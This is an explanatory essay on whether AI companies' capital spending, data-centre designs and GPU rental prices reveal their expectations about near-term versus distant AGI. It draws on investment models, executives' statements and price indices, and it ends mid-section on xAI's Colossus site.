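# Which investment choices would tell short AGI timelines from long ones

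## Two expectations about AGI and what counts as evidence between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human. Nobody has a reliable way to forecast when it will arrive. Surveys, prediction markets and extrapolated trends give different answers, so some analysts look instead at how companies invest. The largest technology companies put more than $400 billion into chips, buildings and other lasting assets in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Many people conclude from such figures that insiders expect AGI soon.

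Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. It treats what people pay for as evidence of what they expect, perhaps better evidence than what they say. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, describes the spending as an implicit forecast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) works backwards from the spending to the productivity boom that would justify it. But one purchase can fit several forecasts. A company may buy a chip because it expects AGI in 2028, or because a customer has already agreed to rent the chip. An observer can learn about timelines only from decisions that the company would make differently if its forecast were different.

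### The two expectations

The *near-term AGI expectation* is the belief that AGI will more likely than not arrive within about three years of October 2026, so by late 2029. The *steady-scaling expectation* is the belief that AI will keep improving and selling well, but that AGI is a decade or more away, so it won't arrive before late 2036.

Both groups expect demand for AI to grow, so heavy chip buying is consistent with both expectations. They differ over how much a year's delay matters. For a company with the near-term expectation, it uses up a third of the time left before AGI, and its managers expect the world of 2033 to be too different to plan revenue for. The company should therefore pay a lot for speed and care little about a side business that needs six years to mature. A company with the steady-scaling expectation loses roughly a year's profit from the same delay. It has reason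 to watch the cost of each computation, build its brand and sales channels, and expand only as fast as customers' orders justify.

Many people hold neither view, including those who think AI demand is about to collapse and those who expect AGI in the early 2030s. The second group is not small. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was about 2033 in early 2026, using criteria for AGI that are looser than most. Experts have not ruled out either expectation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. The two expectations are best treated as ends of a range, since real boards of directors fall somewhere between them and are often divided.

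Differing definitions of AGI add to the confusion. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two executives who both say "AGI by 2029" may be promising very different machines. Their investment choices depend on what they think those machines will do and what customers will pay for it.

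### Three dates that people often merge

"When will AGI come?" can refer to several moments, and a company's best course depends on the gaps between them.

The *capability date* is when the first system with AGI-level ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The *revenue date* is when such systems start earning large sums. The *service date*, which is not specific to AGI, is when an asset that a company orders today starts working.

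Diffusion, the spread of a new capability through the economy, separates the capability date from the revenue date. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment in products and its effects on society, and note that someone can expect AGI soon but still expect slow diffusion. Electricity is the historical example of slow diffusion, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after it was first adopted. But adopting software doesn't require rewiring factories, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply firms have rebuilt their work around a tool. Some people also argue that a sufficiently capable system would help remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

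If a laboratory's managers expected AGI in 2028 but large revenue from it only in 2034, they would want computing power for research immediately. They would want to repay their debts after 2034, much as a company expecting steady scaling might. An observer who looked only at the debt would therefore mistake them for managers who expect steady scaling.

The service date can mislead in a similar way. Capacity that enters service in 2031 cannot help anyone build AGI by 2029. A company with the near-term expectation might still order it to run AGI afterwards, but the order is not evidence that the company is rushing to build AGI by 2029. These delays affect a lot of spending. Alphabet, the parent of Google, had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to the copy of its accounts at edgar.tools (2026). That was nearly a third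 of the net value of its property and equipment.

### The money terms

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on assets that last more than a year. A company deducts this spending from its profits gradually, through *depreciation*, rather than all at once when it pays the supplier. If it pays $50 million for servers and assigns them a useful life of five years, it normally records a cost of $10 million in each of those years. Assuming a longer life would raise the reported profit in each of those years without changing the cash paid.

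Under a *lease*, a company pays to use someone else's asset for an agreed term. Whoever owns the asset when the term ends bears the risk that nobody wants it any more. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, generally signs data-centre leases with initial terms of five to fifteen years and equipment leases of two years, according to the filing reproduced on edgar.tools.

A *bond* is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest and returns the principal on a fixed date, the bond's *maturity*. A *dividend* is cash a company pays to its shareholders, and in a *buyback* it buys its own shares from them. Both take money out of the business, so a company with little cash to spare must choose between them and more data centres.

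### What a data centre consists of

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas for OpenAI. The site requires $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, about two years of building work, and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. The computing equipment is the largest cost, and the split is similar across whole companies. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, and land, buildings and related assets make up the rest. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reports that two-thirds went on short-lived assets,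 chiefly processors.

Those processors have short lives by industrial standards. Technology companies depreciate them over five or six years, whereas steel mills and rail tracks took 40 to 45 (Fortune, 2026). Buildings last far longer than processors, and Microsoft now depreciates its buildings over 25 years instead of 15. Transformers and power lines commonly last for decades.

The waiting times also differ. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates them for chips (GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation), data centres and chip factories. *The IEA Weighs in* (2026), a newsletter summary of the IEA's latest report, gives figures for memory and electrical equipment, and an earlier IEA report covers transmission lines in advanced economies.

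| What the buyer needs | Rough wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs, up to the low thousands | Almost none | Epoch AI |
| Purchased GPUs, tens of thousands | Half a year | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of GPUs | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI |
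| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A new transmission line | 4–8 years | IEA |

These are estimates, and individual projects differ widely from them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity. Money and determination can evidently shorten construction, and how much a company will pay for speed is informative. But they cannot remove every delay. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027.

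Starting a building commits a company to spending less than the project's headline price, because the largest item, the GPUs, can be ordered later. If a company breaks ground on a two-year project in late 2026, it must secure land and power at once, but given these waiting times it could leave the GPU order until early 2028, or would need to order sooner if memory stays scarce.

### Who makes the decisions

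*Frontier labs*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models. Their managers see unreleased systems and internal research, so their choices should reveal the most about the capability date. But they also need to raise money, and they make some of the boldest public forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a forecast attracts capital and observers then cite the capital as support for the forecast.

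*Hyperscalers*, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run very large cloud data centres. A hyperscaler can justify a new site without any view on AGI if it expects customers to rent the space. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that all three reported more demand for AI capacity than they could supply, even though market analysts could not yet trace appreciable returns to the AI investment. Google is in both groups, which makes its capital spending especially hard to interpret.

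A chip maker that starts a new factory in 2026 will sell most of its output in the 2030s, so the decision to build reflects a guess about demand in that decade. Either expectation about AGI could support building. If chip makers hold back, they may doubt AGI, or they may only doubt that today's customers will still be able to pay.

*Lenders* have the narrowest interest. A bondholder receives only the agreed interest and principal if the borrower prospers, and may lose heavily if it fails. Even a bondholder who sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2029 earns nothing extra if it arrives. Lenders' choices therefore mostly reveal how likely they think the borrower is to default.

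Lenders' opinions have started to limit how much AI companies can build. The IEA judges that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building now depends on sentiment in the capital markets. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. If a lab wants ten gigawatts but its backers will finance only four, an observer who sees four being built could underestimate how much the lab wanted.

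### How far one decision should move an observer

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on how informative a decision is. It is the probability that a company with one expectation would take the decision, divided by the probability that a company with the other would take it. To use it, an observer multiplies the odds held beforehand:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, 30 of 100 companies hold the near-term expectation ("believers") and 70 hold the steady-scaling expectation ("doubters"). An observer who picks a company at random starts with a 30% probability that it is a believer.

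Suppose that 90% of believers and 80% of doubters would expand their data centres this year, which makes 27 believers and 56 doubters. If the observer learns that the chosen company is expanding, the chance that it is a believer rises from 30% to about 33% (27 in 83). The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or just over 1.1.

Suppose that 60% of believers but only 10% of doubters would take some other decision, a ratio of 6. Eighteen believers and seven doubters then take it, so seeing someone take it raises the chance that they are a believer from 30% to 72%. A decision is a *discriminating choice* if believers take it much more often than doubters do. It need not be large or expensive, and most believers need not take it.

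A company that declines to expand in the first case is probably a doubter. Only 3 believers and 14 doubters hold back, so the chance that such a company is a believer falls to 18%. Declining to expand is therefore fairly strong evidence of a company's beliefs, although expanding is only weak evidence.

The hard part is estimating how often doubters would act the same way. Appetite for risk, access to cheap money and fear of a rival can each lead a doubter to invest like a believer. If rivalry alone raised the share of doubters who would do so in the second case from 10% to 30%, the observer's final probability that the company is a believer would be 46% instead of 72%. An inference from one decision is therefore always provisional. Even a perfect inference would reveal only what the company believes about AGI, and that belief could be wrong.

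Several pieces of weak evidence add up to less when they share a cause. Five decisions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise the observer's probability from 30% to about 41% if the decisions were independent given what the companies believe. Such decisions rarely are. When five companies raise their budgets in the same quarter because customers are waiting for capacity, the observer learns about customer demand and has something closer to one observation than to five.

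## Why total AI spending says little about timelines

Five American companies account for most spending on AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In June 2026 Wachter and Wachter used company accounts and forecasts to add up the five companies' capital expenditure. The total was $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of American GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecoms investment in the late 1990s.

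The forecasts have risen since June. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) found that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Oracle plans to spend $92.5 billion in the fiscal year ending May 2027, according to AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investment article.

| $ billions | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in June | 2026, as of autumn | 2027, as estimated in June |
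|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 21 | 65 | 92.5 (year to May 2027) | 105 |
| Total | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |
| Source | Wachter and Wachter | Wachter and Wachter | Fitzgerald; AktienCheck for Oracle | Wachter and Wachter |

The 2027 column is less certain than the rest because no company had published a formal figure for that year when Wachter and Wachter wrote. They based their estimates on signed contracts and leases, including $196.6 billion of Microsoft leases that had not yet begun. Amazon has since indicated that it will spend markedly more in 2027 than in 2026, AktienCheck reports. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers is as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall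 Street trema*.

These totals are an imprecise measure of AI spending and a worse measure of beliefs about AGI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, robots and satellites. Oracle's leaves out the chips that some customers buy themselves and install in its data centres. Meta raised its 2026 spending range by $10 billion in April, citing mainly higher component prices. Microsoft cut its spending plans by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Neither change reflected a shift in the company's faith in AGI.

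### From spending to a productivity jump

Still, nobody spends $755 billion in a year without expecting something large. Wachter and Wachter try to work out how large.

They start by assuming that the companies are not wasting money, so the last dollar invested just breaks even. AI equipment has to earn a lot to break even. They set the required return at 15% a year and assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete annually, so each dollar of equipment must bring in 40 cents a year.

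Next they estimate that the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment before the boom, assuming that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced the quarter that was wearing out. From 2024 through 2027 the companies will have spent $2,452 billion, counting the estimate for 2027, partly to replace old equipment and partly to expand the stock.

In the model, a company whose AI operations become twice as productive wants twice as much equipment. The expansion therefore gives the size of the productivity gain:

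jump = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the original stock that survives the first year. The 1.75 is the enlarged stock plus three more years of replacing a quarter of it. A jump smaller than 2.7 times would mean the companies are losing money on the margin. If equipment depreciates by 15% a year instead of 25%, the same formula gives about 2.2.

Wachter and Wachter treat this 2.7-fold jump as a gain that had already happened by 2024, not as a forecast of AGI, and they set the chance of another one before 2029 at practically zero. Their model accounts for all the spending through 2027, even though no one in the model expects AGI.

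The more dramatic scenarios come from a separate assumption that there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. With no further jump, AI adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. With one more it adds about 20%, and with two it adds 58%, which the paper calls the singularity. The paper uses 50% because that is the maximum uncertainty for a yes-or-no event, and because published forecasts vary so widely. It does not derive the probability from the capex figures.

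Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that if companies were already anticipating later jumps, some of the spending would reflect that and the original jump would be smaller. Their equation for desired equipment shows how much room this leaves. If *p* is the chance of a jump next year and *J* is its size, then

desired equipment = original stock × gain so far × (1 − *p* + *p* × *J*^(2/3))^(3/2)

Every row below gives the same answer, about 2.7 times the original stock.

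| Productivity gain so far | Chance of a jump next year | Size of that jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | None | – |
| 1.9-fold | 50% | 1.9-fold |
| None | 50% | 4.9-fold |
| None | 25% | 10-fold |

A cloud company with a long queue of customers would buy the same amount as a company betting on a transformation, even though the first might belong in the top row and the second in the bottom row.

Results for individual companies also suggest that spending is a poor measure of conviction about AGI. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the exercise for each of the five companies, the implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, by far the highest. Oracle's figure is probably high because it spent only $5 billion in 2022 and then signed very large contracts, not because it is far more convinced about AGI than the others. By early 2026 its customers had committed to $553 billion of future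 purchases, over four times as much as a year before.

### Next year's odds and the years after

In the model's simplest form, the equation includes the chance of a jump next year but nothing about the years after that. Economists call this form frictionless, meaning that companies can expand as fast as they like at a constant price.

Suppose that one manager expects AGI in 2029 and another expects it never to arrive. In 2026 both think a jump in 2027 is very unlikely, so both order the same amount. The manager who expects AGI in 2029 loses nothing by waiting until 2028 to order, since the equipment will arrive within the year. Buying in 2026 would mean paying for machines that age before they are needed. Similarly, in Wachter and Wachter's simulation, the 50% chance of a jump in 2029 does not affect purchases until 2028, when the desired stock rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion.

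The result changes if tripling capacity in one year costs much more than tripling it over three. The manager who expects AGI in 2029 then has to start early, so orders placed in 2026 give some evidence of what that manager expects for 2029. Real data centres are much closer to this case, because electrical transformers and gas turbines take years to arrive.

Wachter and Wachter note that expectations about later years matter once such costs exist, but they don't estimate how much. Their simulations assume that companies close a third of the gap to their desired stock each year from 2029. They avoided the textbook treatment, in which investment surges after a jump and then slows, because actual spending has sped up. That could mean that expectations keep rising, or that suppliers are slowly catching up with orders that companies wanted filled in 2024. The annual total doesn't show which explanation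 is right, although a breakdown by type of asset and delivery date might help.

### Whether only AGI could pay for it

David Cahn, an investor at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, takes the opposite view. His 2025 piece *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* argued that "Nothing short of AGI" could justify the build-outs then under discussion, which ran to 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were increasingly pursuing ordinary adoption. He thought Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave and the AI labs were going all in, and he could find no objective except AGI to explain it.

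Total AI spending is evidence of what companies believe about timelines only if they really intend to build what they propose and ordinary AI could not earn enough to pay for it. They must also be setting their budgets by expected returns rather than, say, out of fear of each other.

Wachter and Wachter disagree with Cahn on the claim about ordinary AI. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further jumps, AI grows to 8% of the economy and supports about $1.76 trillion of equipment. At the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that they use, this would be 141 gigawatts, more than Cahn's 100. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the highest estimate they cite, it would be only 44, so the argument about AGI depends heavily on the price of a gigawatt.

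Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much business the data centres would need. If we add up purchases year by year and subtract a quarter of the stock each year for ageing, the five companies would have about $2.2 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027. If each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year in gross profit (revenue less running costs such as electricity and staff, but before depreciation), the total required is roughly $865 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter's formula assumes that most of the buying happens at the start of the period, which gives a smaller stock of $1.67 trillion and a required gross profit of about $670 billion a year.

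How frightening this looks depends on the assumptions:

- With a required return of 8% and depreciation of 15%, the year-by-year calculation gives about $620 billion instead of $865 billion.
- Some of the profit isn't new. By the same arithmetic, the equipment the companies owned in 2022 already had to bring in about $250 billion a year.
- If AI suppliers keep a third of what their customers gain, the customers must gain between $2.0 trillion and $2.6 trillion a year. That is 6% to 8% of American GDP, though many of the customers are abroad. Cheap rival models could push the suppliers' share well below a third, and the necessary gain would rise to match.

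To clear this bar, AI would have to become one of the largest industries in the world, but it wouldn't necessarily have to be AGI. Very good software for programming, customer service and advertising might be sufficient if enough people paid for it. Microsoft's AI revenue was running at $37 billion a year in early 2026, up 123% from a year earlier, and two more years of that growth would take it past $180 billion. People who expect steady scaling can find this plausible. If it seems absurd, that is a reason to think the companies are making a mistake, not that they expect AGI.

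Cahn's own observations also count against reading AI spending as a forecast of AGI. He noted that spending was climbing in 2025 while prominent researchers were pushing back their AGI dates, and described this as a divergence between the probabilities of AGI implied by the market and by the science. He attributed the researchers' caution partly to slowing progress, a judgement that later models have made out of date. Still, if spending kept rising while expectations of AGI receded, something other than AGI was more likely driving it.

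### A hundred dollars of data centre

An invented example shows why both expectations lead companies to build. A company spends $100 on a data centre that runs for five years. The yearly columns show the cash it receives after running costs, and the last column shows the total value of that cash in today's money, using the 15% required return. The company should build if that total is above $100.

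| What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in three years | $35 | $35 | $35 | $80 | $80 | $165 |
| Steady growth | $35 | $35 | $35 | $35 | $35 | $117 |
| Slowdown | $35 | $25 | $15 | $10 | $5 | $67 |

A company should build if it is sure of AGI or sure of steady growth. Even a company that rules out AGI should build unless it thinks the chance of a slowdown is above about 35%. An observer who sees a company build can therefore infer that it doesn't expect a slowdown, but not whether it expects AGI.

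The slowdown row would look better if the company could rent the building to ordinary cloud customers. The AGI row rests on a shakier assumption, that property rights, contracts and prices largely survive AGI. If the company expects the payments in years 4 and 5 to be meaningless, because governments have taken control or money matters less, the data centre is worth only $80 and the company shouldn't build it for profit. A company that expects AGI by 2029 might then spend less than one that doubts it, or spend for reasons that have little to do with financial return.

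### What a fully convinced investor would spend

If the AGI row is right, the return is much higher than under steady growth, so a company that believes in it should want many more data centres. Total spending might therefore matter after all, if it is more than doubters would spend or less than believers would.

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), gives a benchmark. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which produce more computing power and better software, so AI can take over more of the tasks that people now do. Output grows, and some of it is reinvested in AI. A single planner chooses how much the world invests to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how things will turn out.

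Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the planner's best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The five companies spent $381 billion that year, about one sixty-fifth as much, and their 2026 spending is still about one-thirtieth of the planner's figure. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* gives a more modest estimate, in which investment in computing may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. It stresses that these results are preliminary.

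A gap this wide is weaker evidence than it first appears that the companies do not believe anything like what the planner knows, because there are several other reasons for it. The planner counts the benefits to everyone in the world, whereas a company can count only what it can charge for. The planner also doesn't have to persuade bondholders. And although the model includes costs of rapid expansion, real chip makers could not have filled $25 trillion of orders in 2025 at any price.

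Uncertainty should also reduce investment, and an optional part of *GATE* models it, but uncertainty alone does not close the gap. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes simulations in which more than a fifth of annual output is reinvested in AI even when the planner is unsure how much computing power automation requires.

The model also treats computing power, adjusted for better software, as the main route to automation, and it leaves out limits on data. A manager might expect AGI by 2029 but think it depends on a research idea that nobody has had yet. For that manager, buying ten times as many chips would be a poor use of money, so modest spending would be consistent with a short timeline.

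The gap should move an observer only slightly, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 95% of doubters would spend as little as the companies do, and that 70% of believers would too, because of limits on finance and supply. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that a company was a believer should then lower that to 24%. The gap does count against a company having both complete conviction and unlimited funds, but every company's funds are limited, so a completely convinced one could still spend this little.

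### Rivalry, spare cash and circular forecasts

Sarma and colleagues give the best reason for treating capex as an implicit forecast, which is that the people spending the money can lose a great deal. Spending in earlier AI booms was far smaller. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. In 2025 the five companies spent that much roughly every twelve hours.

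They also raise three objections, and the one about rivalry seems the most damaging. A company might invest to keep a competitor from reaching AGI first, even if it doubts that anyone will reach it soon. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an earlier essay by Cahn, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you control the only AI company in the world and know that AI will be as transformative as the internet. Cahn thinks you would wait for revenue, see how the cooling systems performed and adjust your designs before committing to several years of building.

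On this account, companies build because they are optimistic about AI, but they build so fast largely because of competition. When Cahn wrote, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were defending a cloud market worth about $250 billion a year. Whenever one of them spent more, the others had a reason to follow, and land and power were scarce enough that a company that waited could lose them. Overbuilding may even be rational for a company that can survive large write-offs if its smaller competitors can't. Cahn adds that strong believers in AI have a reason to build slowly, since rapid progress could make today's buildings obsolete.

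Wachter and Wachter accept that rivalry could inflate their estimate. If the winner takes most of the market, each company may build for a share that the companies can't all have. They also mention that managers who are cautious or attached to the status quo may invest less than their own forecasts justify, which would lower the estimate. These errors could partly cancel, but nobody has measured either.

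Another objection is that companies may be investing in AI for lack of better options. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the handful of companies earning a very large share of the technology industry's profits have few other investments as attractive as AI. This objection was more persuasive when the companies were paying from spare cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months covered in AktienCheck's November article. A company in that position is using up its cash or borrowing to keep building, which suggests that it is confident in demand for AI, though a full order book would give it that confidence without any belief in AGI.

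The remaining objection is circularity. Besides the loop between bold forecasts and fundraising, the same forecasts can be counted twice. Wachter and Wachter's 50% chances in 2029 and 2030 rest partly on published AGI forecasts, and they compare their scenarios with statements by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk. Citing the singularity scenario as independent market evidence for those forecasts would be using the forecasts to support themselves. The part of the estimate that comes from investment data alone is the 2.7-fold jump, which in the model was over before 2024.

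## Whether AI data centres can be put to ordinary use

A data centre can pay for itself without AGI only if somebody wants it for other work. An asset is *fungible* if its owner can switch it to another use at little cost. The more fungible a data centre is, the less its buyer loses by being wrong about AGI, and the less the purchase reveals about what the buyer believes.

The amount at risk is:

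loss if AGI does not come = cost × (1 − share of value recovered in other uses)

The share recovered is what the asset would earn in its next-best use, in today's money and after conversion costs, divided by what the buyer paid. On a $10 billion campus, the loss is $2 billion if 80% is recovered and $8 billion if only 20% is.

Suppose that AGI by 2029 would bring the owner $20 billion more than either campus cost. A doubter who gives that a 10% chance has an expected gain of $2 billion. This is slightly more than the expected loss of $1.8 billion on the adaptable campus (90% of $2 billion), so the doubter would build it. The expected loss on the specialised campus is $7.2 billion (90% of $8 billion), so the doubter would not build that one. A believer who gives AGI a 60% chance would build both, so only the decision on the specialised campus would tell the two investors apart.

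The share of a data centre's cost recovered through ordinary use can exceed 100%, in which case the investment pays off without AGI. But the share can fall sharply if AGI fails to arrive because AI has broadly disappointed. Many owners will then look for a second use in the same year, and each will recover less than today's prices suggest.

### What each part can do

Land and the grid connection usually keep their value best. The same power supply can run databases, advertising systems or chatbots, and new transmission lines are slow to build, so almost any operator would find a site that already has power attractive. Some AI data centres now stand on sites originally prepared for cryptocurrency mining.

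Location matters more. A company can train a model far from its customers, so it may put a gigawatt campus wherever power is available. Serving a chatbot from there works fairly well, because an answer takes seconds and a few hundredths of a second of extra delay hardly matters. The delay is a bigger problem for choosing an advertisement while a page loads, and databases often need to be near the programs that use them. A remote campus that loses its only tenant is also hard to fill, because few customers need a whole gigawatt.

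A data centre building outlasts several generations of processors, so its owner can refill it with whatever machines are in demand at the time, as long as the cooling suits them.

Cooling is less adaptable. A rack of current Nvidia processors needs liquid piped to the chips, while ordinary servers are mostly cooled by air. The Nvidia rack can also draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack of ordinary servers. An owner who filled the same floor space with ordinary servers would therefore have to rework the cooling and would leave about nine-tenths of the power unused. Using the original racks to serve existing AI models avoids both problems. Sequoia Capital points out that the right power density is also hard to choose in advance, because it depends on how efficient the next processors are.

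The network is the part most closely tied to training. In a large training run, tens of thousands of processors work on one model and exchange results after every step, so a single slow link can hold up the others. Inference is much easier to divide, because a few processors, or one rack, can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the building. A company that rents a training cluster for inference therefore gets a lot of expensive cabling and switches it doesn't need.

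The accelerators (GPUs and similar AI processors) are nearly useless for ordinary databases and web hosting, but they can serve existing models if they have enough memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 6 with 192 gigabytes, before counting the space for customers' conversations. Processors with too little memory can still run smaller models, but access to those models usually sells for less.

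Advertising and recommendation systems are a second use that doesn't depend on selling AI. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that a language model now processes every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels. She credited newer advertising models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions, such as purchases. Meta has also begun continuously training a large model on recommendation data, so even some of its training-grade equipment has a use in its ordinary business. Few other companies could use so many accelerators this way, because few have as many users as Meta, which has 3.6 billion.

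### What executives have said about spare capacity

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presents adaptability as a strategy. On the company's October 2025 earnings call (Microsoft, 2025), he described a "fungible fleet" that handles every stage of AI work, from training to inference, along with recommendation engines, databases and streaming. This means that Microsoft plans for several kinds of demand and can move some equipment between them. But the fleet includes ordinary processors, so the claim doesn't mean that a hall of GPUs can become a database centre.

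TechRadar reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the shareholders' meeting in May 2026 that a cloud business was "definitely on the table" if Meta ended up with surplus capacity. By July he was receiving many offers for Meta's compute at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". If such an offer were 20% above cost, the formula would give a recovery of 120%, and the loss on a $10 billion campus would become a gain of $2 billion.

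An analyst asked Zuckerberg why Meta was also buying capacity from other companies. He answered that there was nowhere near enough compute to meet demand. He thought it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's capacity for a short-term profit when the company could earn a higher margin from AI services that run on the same machines. Someone who expects a decade of good software sales could reason this way just as easily as someone who expects AGI soon.

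Li's remarks are more useful because they separate Meta's early commitments from the decisions it can delay. For 2028 and beyond, Meta is building data centres and networks now but will decide on servers later, so that it can match its spending to the pace of AI adoption. Li also expects the capacity to be valuable whether or not Meta's models are at the frontier, which suggests that Meta doesn't see its sites purely as a route to AGI.

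These executives were all speaking to shareholders who were nervous about the spending, so they had a strong reason to describe the assets as easy to reuse. Meta's free cash flow was only $784 million in the quarter, after $31.1 billion of capital expenditure. Rental prices are a better check on that claim because renters are spending their own money.

### What older chips rent for

If AI processors became worthless when a newer model appeared, buying them would be a risky short-term investment. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the hourly prices that 75 providers post and groups the chips by age.

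| Chips, by release date | Median rent, October 2024 | Median rent, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The middle group includes Nvidia's A100 and H100, which ran much of the world's AI work before the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Their rental prices held up for two years while far better chips arrived. The medians are rough, though. Part of the rise in the newest group's median probably comes from the expensive B200 entering the listings. In October 2024 the oldest chips had a higher median price than the middle group, which suggests that the mix of providers affects the medians considerably.

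Other sources also found that GPU prices were firm during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rents and a run on GPUs, which it attributed to demand for Anthropic's Claude models, the popularity of free-to-download models, and the money AI labs had raised. Digital Citizen reported rising prices for the B200 and apparently even for the A100, which dates from 2020.

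In spring 2026, the investor Tunguz took a change in hourly chip prices as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need newer hardware. The gap between the price of a B200 and that of the older H200 had almost vanished in late 2025, then widened again to $1.80. In a shortage, though, an old chip can earn more than it did last year and still fall behind its replacement.

Rent also differs from resale value, because the buyer of a four-year-old processor is paying for all the rent it will earn from then on, including any years after the shortage ends. The 2026 prices therefore show a high recovery if AI demand stays strong, as people with the steady-scaling expectation assume. They are a much weaker guide to recovery in a slump, when the labs' investors might stop paying for compute as well.

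### Which designs are a bet on training

Most of the money in an AI data centre goes into things that can serve customers. Only the extra spent on features specific to giant training runs could count as a bet on training frontier models. The clearest example is a very fast network that connects all the processors on a campus, or links several campuses into one machine. Other examples would be accelerators with a lot of computing power but little memory, and a remote site with poor data links and no plausible second tenant.

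Dense racks and liquid cooling are weaker signs, because they are also useful for running large models after training. Microsoft said on a later call that the two storeys and liquid cooling of its Fairwater design let it pack GPUs closely for large-scale training, and that a dedicated network links the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. Only the long-distance link and part of the internal network look specific to training. If such features made up 10% of a $10 billion campus and were worthless for anything else, the buyer could lose $1 billion. Someone who doubts short timelines could easily accept that risk, since a company that expects steady scaling also trains frontier models to sell.

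Colossus 1, in Memphis, is a good test because its owner switched it to another use. xAI, now part of SpaceX, originally used it to train its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX rented the whole site, with its 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, to its rival Anthropic.

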